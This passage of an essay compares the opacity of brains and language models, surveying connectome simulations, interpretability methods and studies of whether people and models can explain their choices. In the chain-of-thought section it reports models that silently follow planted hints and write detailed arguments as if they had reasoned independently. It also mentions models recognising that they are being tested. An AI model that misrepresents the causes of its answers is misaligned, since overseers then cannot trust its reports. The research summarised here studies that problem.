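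Neurons also influence one another by releasing chemicals that spread beyond the synapse, and a wiring map does not show these routes. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986. Researchers have since measured how activity spreads from one neuron to another in living worms and found that the wiring alone does not predict this spread well.

### A simulated fly brain

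Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much a connectome could explain without this information. They simulated 127,400 neurons from an earlier map of a fly's brain and gave every neuron the same electrical properties. Each neuron has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts and changes every millisecond according to:

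dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

Here g is the combined input from other neurons. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 for each synapse between the two if the upstream neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The effect fades within a few milliseconds. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires and v returns to −52. The researchers took the wiring from the map and almost everything else from earlier studies, and chose only the 0.275 to suit the model.

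They then activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar. The activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, the tube it feeds through. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The response therefore depended on the fly's particular wiring.

The model also made a new prediction about a group of taste neurons called Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weak salt. In the simulation, they suppressed feeding, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar. When the researchers used light to activate the same neurons in living flies, the flies behaved as predicted.

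Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were consistent with their experiments. However, 106 of these predictions were about whether activating a particular type of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis. The researchers were right about 101, but only 14 of the types had this effect, so always guessing "no" would have been right 92 times. The model did better than that, correctly identifying ten of the 14 with one false alarm. On the remaining predictions, its accuracy was 84%.

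The simulation's failures show which missing facts mattered. In living flies, a type of neuron called Phantom triggers feeding, probably by silencing another neuron that inhibits it. In the simulation, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another type, Usnea, seems to rely on chemical signals that the model leaves out. The model also leaves out the shapes of neurons and the fly's internal state, such as hunger, which affects whether it eats. Shiu and colleagues expected the model to do poorly wherever these things matter, and did not expect its exact firing rates to be right.

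### Flies that seem to play video games

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain code Eon released was based on the 2024 model, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. The 2024 paper lists Eon as one author's current address, so the company had relevant expertise. But outsiders could not check how much of the simulated body's behaviour came from the brain model and how much from the link.

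After the male connectome came out in September, people posted videos of virtual flies playing Beat Saber and Doom and steering a robot. Mineault looked for the source code and concluded that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the whole way from sensing to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on a single track and could not play others, so it barely used what it saw. Other developers added a flexible program on top of the connectome and trained it to play, or retrained the connections themselves. Such training can get good results from many networks, so we learn little about the fly from their success. According to Mineault, making an intact connectome sense and act by itself is still a research problem.

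### Neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand

Researchers can't check what their methods find in a brain against a known right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on a system that people fully understand, the MOS 6502. This 1970s chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the switches it computes with. The map made it possible to simulate the chip perfectly, so the researchers could record or disable any transistor. They treated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour.

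Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses the result to control other circuits, such as one that adds two numbers. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods would lead to that description.

They first disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study patients with brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were needed for only one game. Those transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, which one game happened to need at start-up and the others did not. From these results, a researcher might have wrongly announced the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor".

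Next, the researchers looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They found some with strong patterns, like those neuroscientists report for neurons in the visual system, but the ones they examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms resembling brain waves, which were by-products of the computation. The researchers also used a statistical method to infer how each region influenced the others, and it got some links right but missed some. Another method, which condenses the activity of all the transistors into a few patterns, detected the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Nobody could have worked out from these results how the chip computes.

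Jonas and Kording acknowledged several objections. A chip differs from a brain in its parts, speed and origin, and they warned against generalising too readily from one to the other. They used classic methods, and newer ones might do better. The games also ran without a player and exercised many functions at once. If the chip had repeated a single sum, disabling transistors might have revealed the circuit that adds. They answered that neuroscientists can seldom isolate one function in a brain either, and that the chip should have been easier to understand because it is smaller, has only one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time.

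Researchers explained the fly's compass by recording neurons, mapping their wiring and blocking their output, methods closely related to those that failed on the chip. But theorists had proposed rings of this kind decades earlier, so the experimenters knew what to look for and which neurons to block. Jonas and Kording did not start with a theory of the chip to test, and they agreed that testing one would be fairly easy for anyone who could guess the right structure. Their experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that more data alone will explain the brain, but much less reason to think that neuroscience cannot explain brains at all.

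### Predicting what one person will do

Someone could predict a person's decision from a brain scan without understanding how the brain reached it. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked volunteers in a scanner to press a left or a right button whenever they felt like it. A program could predict their choices from brain activity recorded several seconds before they were aware of deciding. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But people are bad at choosing at random, and in 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that a program could predict such choices about as well from a person's previous choices alone.

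Electrodes predict decisions better over shorter periods. In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported on patients who had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. The patients pressed a button whenever they chose. From the activity of 256 neurons, the researchers could predict with more than 80% accuracy that a patient was about to decide to move, 700 milliseconds before the patient was aware of deciding. That is impressive for so few neurons, but the prediction covers only the timing of a finger movement.

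Predictions about conduct that matters to courts are much weaker. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues scanned 96 male prisoners shortly before their release, as they did a task that required self-control. In 2013 they reported that men with low activity in a region involved in self-control had roughly twice the odds of being rearrested within four years. If half of the men with high activity were rearrested, doubling the odds would mean that two thirds of the men with low activity were too. A third of the low-activity men would still not be rearrested, so a judge deciding on bail would learn rather little about an individual man from his scan.

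### Lie detection in court

Companies have sold brain scans as lie detectors, and researchers have reported high accuracy in laboratories. But volunteers in these studies lie because someone has told them to, and little depends on the result, so they have less reason than defendants to try to beat the test. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues found that functional MRI could identify every volunteer who was concealing information, but that accuracy fell to 33% after they taught the volunteers to make unnoticeable finger and toe movements at certain moments.

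American courts have generally refused to admit such scans. In the best-known case, *United States v. Semrau*, a psychologist accused of health-care fraud offered scans as evidence that he had not meant to cheat. The company that scanned him had concluded from one session that he was being deceptive. It blamed tiredness and scanned him again, and this time the result favoured him. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the evidence, partly because nobody knew how often the method was wrong outside the laboratory.

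An Indian court was more receptive. In 2008 a judge in Pune convicted a woman of murdering her former fiancé, relying in part on an EEG test that supposedly showed she remembered the crime. Two years later, in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, India's Supreme Court ruled that the authorities may not force anyone to take such a test.

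## What can be explained inside an artificial network, and how that compares with the brain

An artificial network's developer can read every weight and record every neuron's activity without a scanner, but it is hard to work out what the weights and activity mean.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability research, compares a neural network's weights to a compiled computer program. Programmers write software in a language people can read, with labels such as "income" and "missed payments". A compiler turns it into a string of ones and zeros, and the labels usually disappear. Anyone who has the string can run the program, but has to work out what each part does. A network is harder to understand in one respect, because no readable version ever existed.

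In networks that recognise images, some individual neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated one reason for this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can represent a concept as a direction in its internal activity, called a *feature*, instead of using a separate neuron for it. Many directions can share the same set of neurons, so the network can store more features than it has neurons, which is called *superposition*.

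Suppose a tiny network has two neurons, whose activity can be negative, and has to record whether a text mentions Texas, rabbits or wine. With one neuron per concept, it would have to leave one out. But the activity of the two neurons can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and each concept can have its own direction on that sheet, 120 degrees from the others.

- Texas: 1 on the first neuron, 0 on the second
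- Rabbits: −0.5 on the first, 0.87 on the second
- Wine: −0.5 on the first, −0.87 on the second

To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by that concept's number for the neuron, adds the results, and replaces any negative total with zero. Elhage and colleagues write the whole procedure as:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the concepts that are present, W holds the six numbers above, b is a constant (zero in this example), and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. x′ is the list the network recovers.

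If a text mentions only Texas, the neurons' activities are 1 and 0. The total for Texas is 1. The totals for rabbits and wine are both −0.5, which the network changes to zero, so it correctly recovers Texas alone. If the text mentions Texas and rabbits, the activities add up to 0.5 and 0.87. Texas and rabbits then each get 0.5, half the correct value. If the text mentions all three concepts, the activities cancel out and the network recovers nothing.

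The trick therefore works when the concepts seldom occur together. If each appears in one text in 100, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about three texts in 10,000. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn to exploit this. A network trained to store five features in two dimensions kept only the two most important when the features were usually present, but stored extra ones in superposition when the features were rare.

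In the Texas example, someone who recorded only the second neuron would see its activity rise for rabbits, fall for wine and stay at zero for Texas. However long they recorded, they would not find a single meaning for it. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far their results carried over to real networks, but much later research has assumed that something similar happens in them.

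### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers have to find the directions. From 2023 onwards, many of them tried to do so with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the activity of the first:

1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activity of one layer. For the tiny network above, each record would be a pair of numbers.
2. They train the autoencoder to convert each record into a list of features, usually far longer than the number of neurons, and then to rebuild the record from that list.
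3. During training they penalise it for rebuilding the record inaccurately and for using many features at once. For the tiny network, the cheapest solution is to use three features, one for each direction.
4. They read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label.

Researchers don't have to specify concepts in advance, so the autoencoder can find ones they had not thought of. But the labels are rough. One feature that a researcher might call "Texas" responded mainly to text about law and government in Texas. The penalties also favor a compact description of the activity, which may differ from the description that the model's later layers use.

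Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later judged that it had made serious tactical errors. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had measured progress mostly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of features. The scores improved but remained imperfect, and nobody could say what the improvement revealed about the model. The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Attempts to use them to make a model forget chosen knowledge also went poorly. The team still considers the method useful for discovery.

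### Tracing one answer

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. Anthropic's researchers addressed this in March 2025 with a method called *circuit tracing*. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic was selling at the time.

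A language model alternates between two kinds of layer. *Attention* layers move information from one word to another, and the layers between them process the information at each word. Circuit tracing replaces the second kind:

1. The researchers train a substitute for the processing layers that is built out of features. The one for Haiku had 30 million.
2. They run a prompt and note which features are active. Wherever the substitute's activity differs from the original's, they add a correction, so that the final output is the same.
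3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection between them. A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.
4. They discard the features and connections that had little influence on the output. The standard settings remove about nine features in ten and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.
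5. They group similar features by hand and label the groups.
6. They go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group, and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues used this to find out whether Haiku works out the answer or has simply memorised it when it completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A direct connection also ran from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

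This explanation is comparable to the account of the fly's compass, and the researchers obtained it by studying a commercial language model, without a microscope or years of tracing fibres.

But the Dallas sentence is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. After pruning, a diagram often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, and it covers only one word or fragment of a word. Researchers would need at least 200 diagrams to explain a 200-word letter refusing a loan.

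Without the corrections in step 2, the substitute is a fairly poor copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best substitute for a small 18-layer model on text where the original model gave the correct next word the highest probability, but less than 80%, which excluded the easy cases. The substitute's first choice matched the original's half the time. With the corrections, the two always match, but only because the researchers have filled the gaps with numbers they cannot interpret.

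Matching outputs do not guarantee matching steps, either. A substitute that went straight from Dallas to Austin would give the right word but leave out the original model's intermediate step through Texas. Experiments on the original model can expose such mistakes, if researchers think of the right ones.

The diagrams also don't explain attention, as they show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. When the 18-layer model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had hardly any role in the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mattered mainly by directing attention, which their method leaves out.

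Anthropic developed the method and tested it on its own product, but researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

### More modest aims

Disappointments like these led the DeepMind team to turn to more practical work in late 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team accepted that others might still explain a network completely, but it preferred to judge its own research by measurable results on tasks such as stopping a model from recognising that it is being tested. Wiblin, who had interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours that July, described the hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

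Some researchers thought this conceded too much. One reader replied to the DeepMind post that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, and that researchers who insist on practical uses may miss important discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete with methods that don't examine a model's insides, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it produces any understanding.

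This criticism matters for opacity because an engineer may find, without knowing why, that subtracting a certain direction from a model's activity makes it behave better. This is useful, as lithium is for treating bipolar disorder, but it leaves the mechanism about as opaque as before. The DeepMind team's approach is a sensible way to make models safer, but its successes don't necessarily bring us closer to explaining how the models work.

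### The words that a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a method that is both simple to run and informative about the mechanism. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they aimed to find the concepts that a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it was about to say them. They worked mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

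For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would alter the activity of the final layer, from which the model chooses its next word:

J = average of (change in final activity ÷ small change in this layer's activity)

They took the average over 1,000 ordinary prompts, counting effects on the current word and on later ones. An effect that remains after averaging reflects a general readiness to use a word rather than the context of one sentence. The researchers combined J with the model's table of words to get a direction for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. They call this method the *Jacobian lens* and use the term *J-space* for the patterns it can read.

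In one experiment, researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". In another experiment, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the model's written output.

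The readable patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. To compare their effect with that of the remaining activity, Gurnee and colleagues split the activity associated with a concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the total, and the rest. They repeated the swapping experiment with each part, scaled to the same strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

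Much of what the model does bypasses this small part. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

The lens has limits. It can identify only concepts that have their own single word or word fragment, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack on a model, shows up as two separate words. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Some readings make no sense, including most of those from the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens would reveal every harmful plan, because a well-practised habit might bypass the J-space, as Spanish grammar does.

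Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. They helped develop the theory that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, which the paper's title refers to. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues find many parallels with the J-space and call swapping thoughts an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". They also list differences. For instance, loops of activity sustain a thought in the brain, but the model has nothing equivalent as it passes information through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether a model has experiences.

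In the same collection, Nanda reports that he reproduced the core results on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have some form of this kind of working memory, but is less sure of the more specific claims about it. He expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses but to produce many false alarms.

### Olah's advantages over neuroscientists

Dehaene's envy would not have surprised Olah. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he listed six reasons why his job was easier than a neuroscientist's:

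- He can record every neuron in a network as it responds to millions of images, without noise, and return to the same neurons the next day.
- He knows how strongly each pair of neurons is connected, which even the fly connectome does not record.
- Networks for images apply the same weights at every position in a picture, so there are fewer distinct neurons to study. He counted about 1,000 for early vision in a network called InceptionV1, against about 150 million neurons in the main visual area of the human brain.
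- He can create the image that activates a neuron most strongly, by starting from random dots and adjusting them. If the result is a whole dog's head, the neuron is detecting more than an ear.
- He can switch off any neuron, set it to any value or edit a single weight.
- He and his colleagues can study exactly the same network. They all know that one particular neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars.

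Olah added that his experiments have a moral advantage because they do not hurt animals, though he thought people should consider whether networks might one day deserve moral concern too.

He was writing mostly about image networks, and part of his list applies less well to large language models. Language models also reuse weights, from word to word, but nobody can examine 30 million features one at a time. It is harder to construct the ideal input for a language model, because researchers can't change a word slightly the way they can change the colour of a dot in an image. And outsiders can study the same model only if they can get its weights. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret, so Nanda had to repeat the experiments on a different model.

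The advantages in recording and intervention have held up very well. Nobody can swap "soccer" for "rugby" in a volunteer's brain.

### Neuroscience methods on artificial networks

Several standard methods of neuroscience proved misleading when researchers tried them on artificial networks, even with perfect recordings. Lindsay (2022) collected examples of such tests in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*.

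For decades, neuroscientists have looked for neurons that respond strongly to one kind of stimulus and taken this as a sign that those neurons matter for processing it. Several groups tested this assumption in artificial networks, where they could measure every neuron's response and the network's performance. They found that this selectivity mattered far less than the neuroscience literature would suggest, and in some cases it was associated with worse performance.

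Another common method compares two systems by checking which stimuli produce similar responses in each. If a brain area and a network both respond similarly to cats and dogs but differently to cars, a researcher may conclude that they work alike. A study of networks found that this pattern depends partly on design details unrelated to how the networks do the task. Comparing how activity changed over time gave more consistent results.

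Jonas and Kording's experiment on a games chip had already raised doubts of this kind, but a chip is very different from a brain. Lindsay considers artificial networks a fairer test because they consist of many simple units that combine weighted inputs and learn from experience. Some image networks even predict activity in the visual areas of monkeys' brains. She also sees an advantage in nobody knowing how a trained network works, since researchers can't steer their analysis towards a known answer. Instead, they have to use their analysis to make a prediction and test it by experiment.

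She concludes that recording technology was "never the only bottleneck" in neuroscience. Even with better electrodes, neuroscientists would face the problem that interpretability researchers face now. Brains may even use superposition. Dehaene and colleagues mention recent recordings that suggest overlapping patterns in the front of the brain, though they expect that evolution also produced some specialised cells.

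### What makes brains easier

Brains are easier to explain than artificial networks in some ways. They have specialised regions in roughly the same places from one person to the next. If a stroke patient understands speech but struggles to produce it, a neurologist can suspect damage towards the front of the left hemisphere before seeing a scan. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* suggests that such regions help researchers guess what the neurons inside them are doing. It adds that long or widespread computations use more of the brain's energy, which creates pressure to keep them compact. But it also notes that biological neurons do more complicated things than artificial ones, so each is harder to describe.

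Evolution has also kept people much alike, as Hill argued, so an experiment on 200 volunteers usually has some bearing on everyone else. A new model may behave quite differently from the last, as the reversal in hiring bias showed. Still, Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their main results on two other Claude models, and Nanda's work on Qwen suggests that networks from different companies develop a similar working memory without anyone designing it.

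Finally, people have described one another's behaviour for thousands of years, and psychologists have measured it since the nineteenth century. They know, for example, that most people can hold only three or four things in mind at once. But this knowledge is less reliable than its long history suggests. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology experiments in 2015, only 36% of the repeats gave statistically significant results, compared with nearly all of the originals.

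Most of these advantages help us predict what people will do, but not trace how they decide. Knowing that a brain region is involved in speech does not explain how a person chooses a word. But for a bank or a court, predicting what someone will do may be more useful than tracing how they decide.

### Are they similarly opaque?

The table compares a human brain with a large language model. The entries on access and intervention assume that the researcher has the model's weights.

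| Dimension | Human brain | Large language model | Which is more opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A blurred view of the whole, or a few hundred neurons in some patients | Every neuron and every weight | The brain |
| Intervention | Pulses that affect large numbers of neurons at once | Exact changes to any neuron, feature or weight | The brain |
| Theory | Good accounts of some small circuits and a long record of behaviour, but no account of a whole complex decision | Exact rules for each neuron and for training, but only partial accounts of single answers | Neither on mechanism; the model on behaviour |
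| Similarity to the observer | The observer has one too | Trained on human language, but with no human body or upbringing | The model |
| Stability over time | Changes with every experience, but slowly and within human limits | Fixed within a version, but the next version may differ sharply | The brain within one version; the model from one version to the next |

The brain and an AI system are "similarly opaque" in the sense that nobody can follow a complicated decision from beginning to end in either. Altman was right that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron, and nobody understands a large language model that way either.

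The reasons differ, however. Neuroscientists cannot get most of the measurements they would need from a living person, and would probably struggle to interpret them if they could. Interpretability researchers can get all the measurements but struggle to interpret them, though they have made quick progress. When Olah wrote his list in 2021, nobody could have traced the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin inside a commercial language model and then changed the answer by editing the middle step. To someone with the weights, a network is now less opaque than a brain in most respects.

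To the refused loan applicant, however, a network is more opaque than a loan officer. The weights are no use to her, and she has no experience of networks comparable to her lifetime of dealing with people. That lifetime lets her make a reasonable guess at why an officer might distrust her, though she is likely to overrate how well she understands him. A regulator without access to the weights is not much better off than she is, but a law could grant that access, which it could not do for the officer's brain.

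Developers can examine a network far more easily than anyone can examine a brain, and without hurting anyone, so people's inability to reveal their own mechanism doesn't excuse developers from doing so. This weakens one argument for the same-standard view. But it doesn't justify demanding complete explanations, because circuit tracing gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of prompts. A regulator could reasonably require the developer of a high-risk model to search it for features linked to a particular danger and report the results, as long as nobody treated failing to find any as proof of safety.

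## Whether people and AI systems can say why they acted

Asking for a reason is much easier than tracing a decision through neurons or features. Altman relied on this when he said that other people can ask Thompson why he thinks something. Psychologists and AI researchers have both tested whether such answers are true, often by changing something that affects a decision and then checking whether the person's or model's answer includes it.

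### Causes that people don't mention

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their best-known study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they chose it for the knit or the workmanship, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone said no.

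In another study, students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, in this case Tide, from 10% to 20%. But students tended to explain their answer by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. If so, an outsider should be able to give the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking 128 students to judge a job applicant from a file. They varied five facts, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. For most judgements, the students' reports of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file, and hardly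 matched the real influences. Both groups were accurate only about judgements of the applicant's intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that grades count. If loan officers are like these students, a refused applicant could often have guessed the officer's explanation.

### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they had never made. They showed 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the volunteer then looked at the chosen photograph again and explained the choice. For three of these pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand over the rejected face instead.

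Volunteers noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and the figure rose to only 26% when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some volunteers praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The explanations for swapped faces were as emotional, detailed and confident as those for faces people had chosen, according to the British Psychological Society (BPS). Johansson told the society that later interviews had ruled out that volunteers were too polite to object.

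This *choice blindness* also affects decisions with higher stakes than choosing between strangers' faces. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 100 people chose between pension options and detected at most 37% of the swaps.

A famous invented explanation came from a patient known as P.S. To treat his epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of his brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. They asked him to pick related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which suited the snow. The left half had not seen the snow, but he explained at once that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

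The researchers knew the real cause of P.S.'s choice, so his explanation was clearly invented. But few people have had this operation, and those who have had severe epilepsy beforehand. An ordinary loan officer's speech areas receive information from both halves of what she sees.

### When people's reasons are accurate

Within a year, critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When the critics reanalysed the job-applicant study, they found clear evidence that people had some access to the causes of their judgements. They suggested studying when people have such access instead of whether they have it at all.

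Another objection to the stocking study, made in *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), is that sceptics have misidentified what the shoppers could have been expected to introspect about. Ben Newell and David Shanks had suggested in 2014 that shoppers might inspect the stockings from left to right and prefer the latest pair unless it seemed worse. Position would then affect the choice only through this habit, and a shopper could honestly deny choosing a pair because it was on the right. This is a fair defence of her denial, but it doesn't support her claim about the knit, because all four pairs had the same knit.

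Choice blindness doesn't prove that people's reasons are false when there is no swap, because someone who fails to notice a swap has forgotten or overlooked what she chose. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but had an interviewer help some volunteers recall the moment of choosing in detail. Those volunteers detected 80% of the swaps. The interview clearly improved their memory of the choice, but it is harder to say whether it improved their knowledge of what caused it.

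People are more accurate when they report their thoughts as they have them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1984 that someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem can give useful evidence about the steps, because the intermediate results are still in mind. For example, someone multiplying 36 by 24 can report that she has just reached 144. Reports from memory are less reliable, and one comparison of several tasks found substantial forgetting or fabrication on every task. People can also be fairly accurate about considerations they weigh deliberately. In 2025 Adam Morris and colleagues reported that people choosing between options with several features often knew how much each feature had influenced their choice.

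A loan officer who says she refused an application because of missed payments is therefore more believable if she worked through a checklist than if she relied on her impression of the applicant. Prejudice is most likely to affect decisions based on impressions, and even an honest officer may be unable to report it.

### How a model added 36 and 59

A language model can also give a plausible explanation that does not match its mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin, also traced how it added 36 and 59. They found two main routes running in parallel. One produced an estimate near 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

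When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers suggested that the model separately learned to do sums and to explain them. Its explanations resemble those in the human text it trained on, but it had to learn its own way of adding.

Children sometimes do something similar. In the 1990s Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave seven- and eight-year-olds problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Most of the children began answering too quickly to be doing the calculation, so they had evidently noticed that the fives cancel out, but for a while they still said they had added and subtracted. The arithmetic example therefore doesn't show that models are unusually bad at explaining themselves. It is also a single case, and the model had answered immediately, without a chain of thought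 to draw on.

### Hints that change the answer

A model's chain of thought comes before its answer, so it is more like thinking aloud than making an excuse afterwards. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often it mentions something that changed the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. They then examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, allowing for switches that would have happened by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases, compared with 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

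Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space. They often wrote a detailed argument for the hinted answer as if they had reached it independently.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers do the test. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, nearly double the earlier figure. The hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated in the meantime, and the AI system that judged the answers used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even at the higher figure, about a quarter of the affected answers did not acknowledge the hint. A regulator that required 70% would pass or fail the same model depending on how the test was done.

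Models that write out their reasoning seem better at saying why they acted than models that don't. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mentioned such cues significantly more often. The result held after the researchers allowed for false positives. Without that correction, a model that mentioned every detail of every question would get a perfect score.

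Simple hints may also make chains of thought look less reliable than they are, because a model can copy a professor's answer without any written working. In 2025, Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that chains of thought almost always mentioned hints that were too complicated to follow without written working. So a chain of thought is most trustworthy when the model cannot do the task without it.

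Models can contradict themselves even when the prompt contains no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer to both questions, with arguments supporting each answer, often enough that the paper classified 13% of pairs as unfaithful. The rate was 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning.

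### Concepts planted by researchers

Researchers have also asked models about their internal activity directly. The experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), on Anthropic's Claude models, worked like this:

1. The researchers recorded a model's activity as it processed a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. This gave them a direction that stood for bread.
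2. They told the model that they might plant a thought in its activity, and asked whether it noticed one.
3. In some trials they added the bread direction while the model processed the question. In control trials they added nothing.
4. They counted a success if the model reported a planted thought and named it before it had written anything that could have given the answer away.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. This result is meaningful because the models that Anthropic sold to the public essentially never reported planted thoughts in the control trials, where no thought had been planted. Models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant had a fairly high rate of false alarms and did no better than chance overall.

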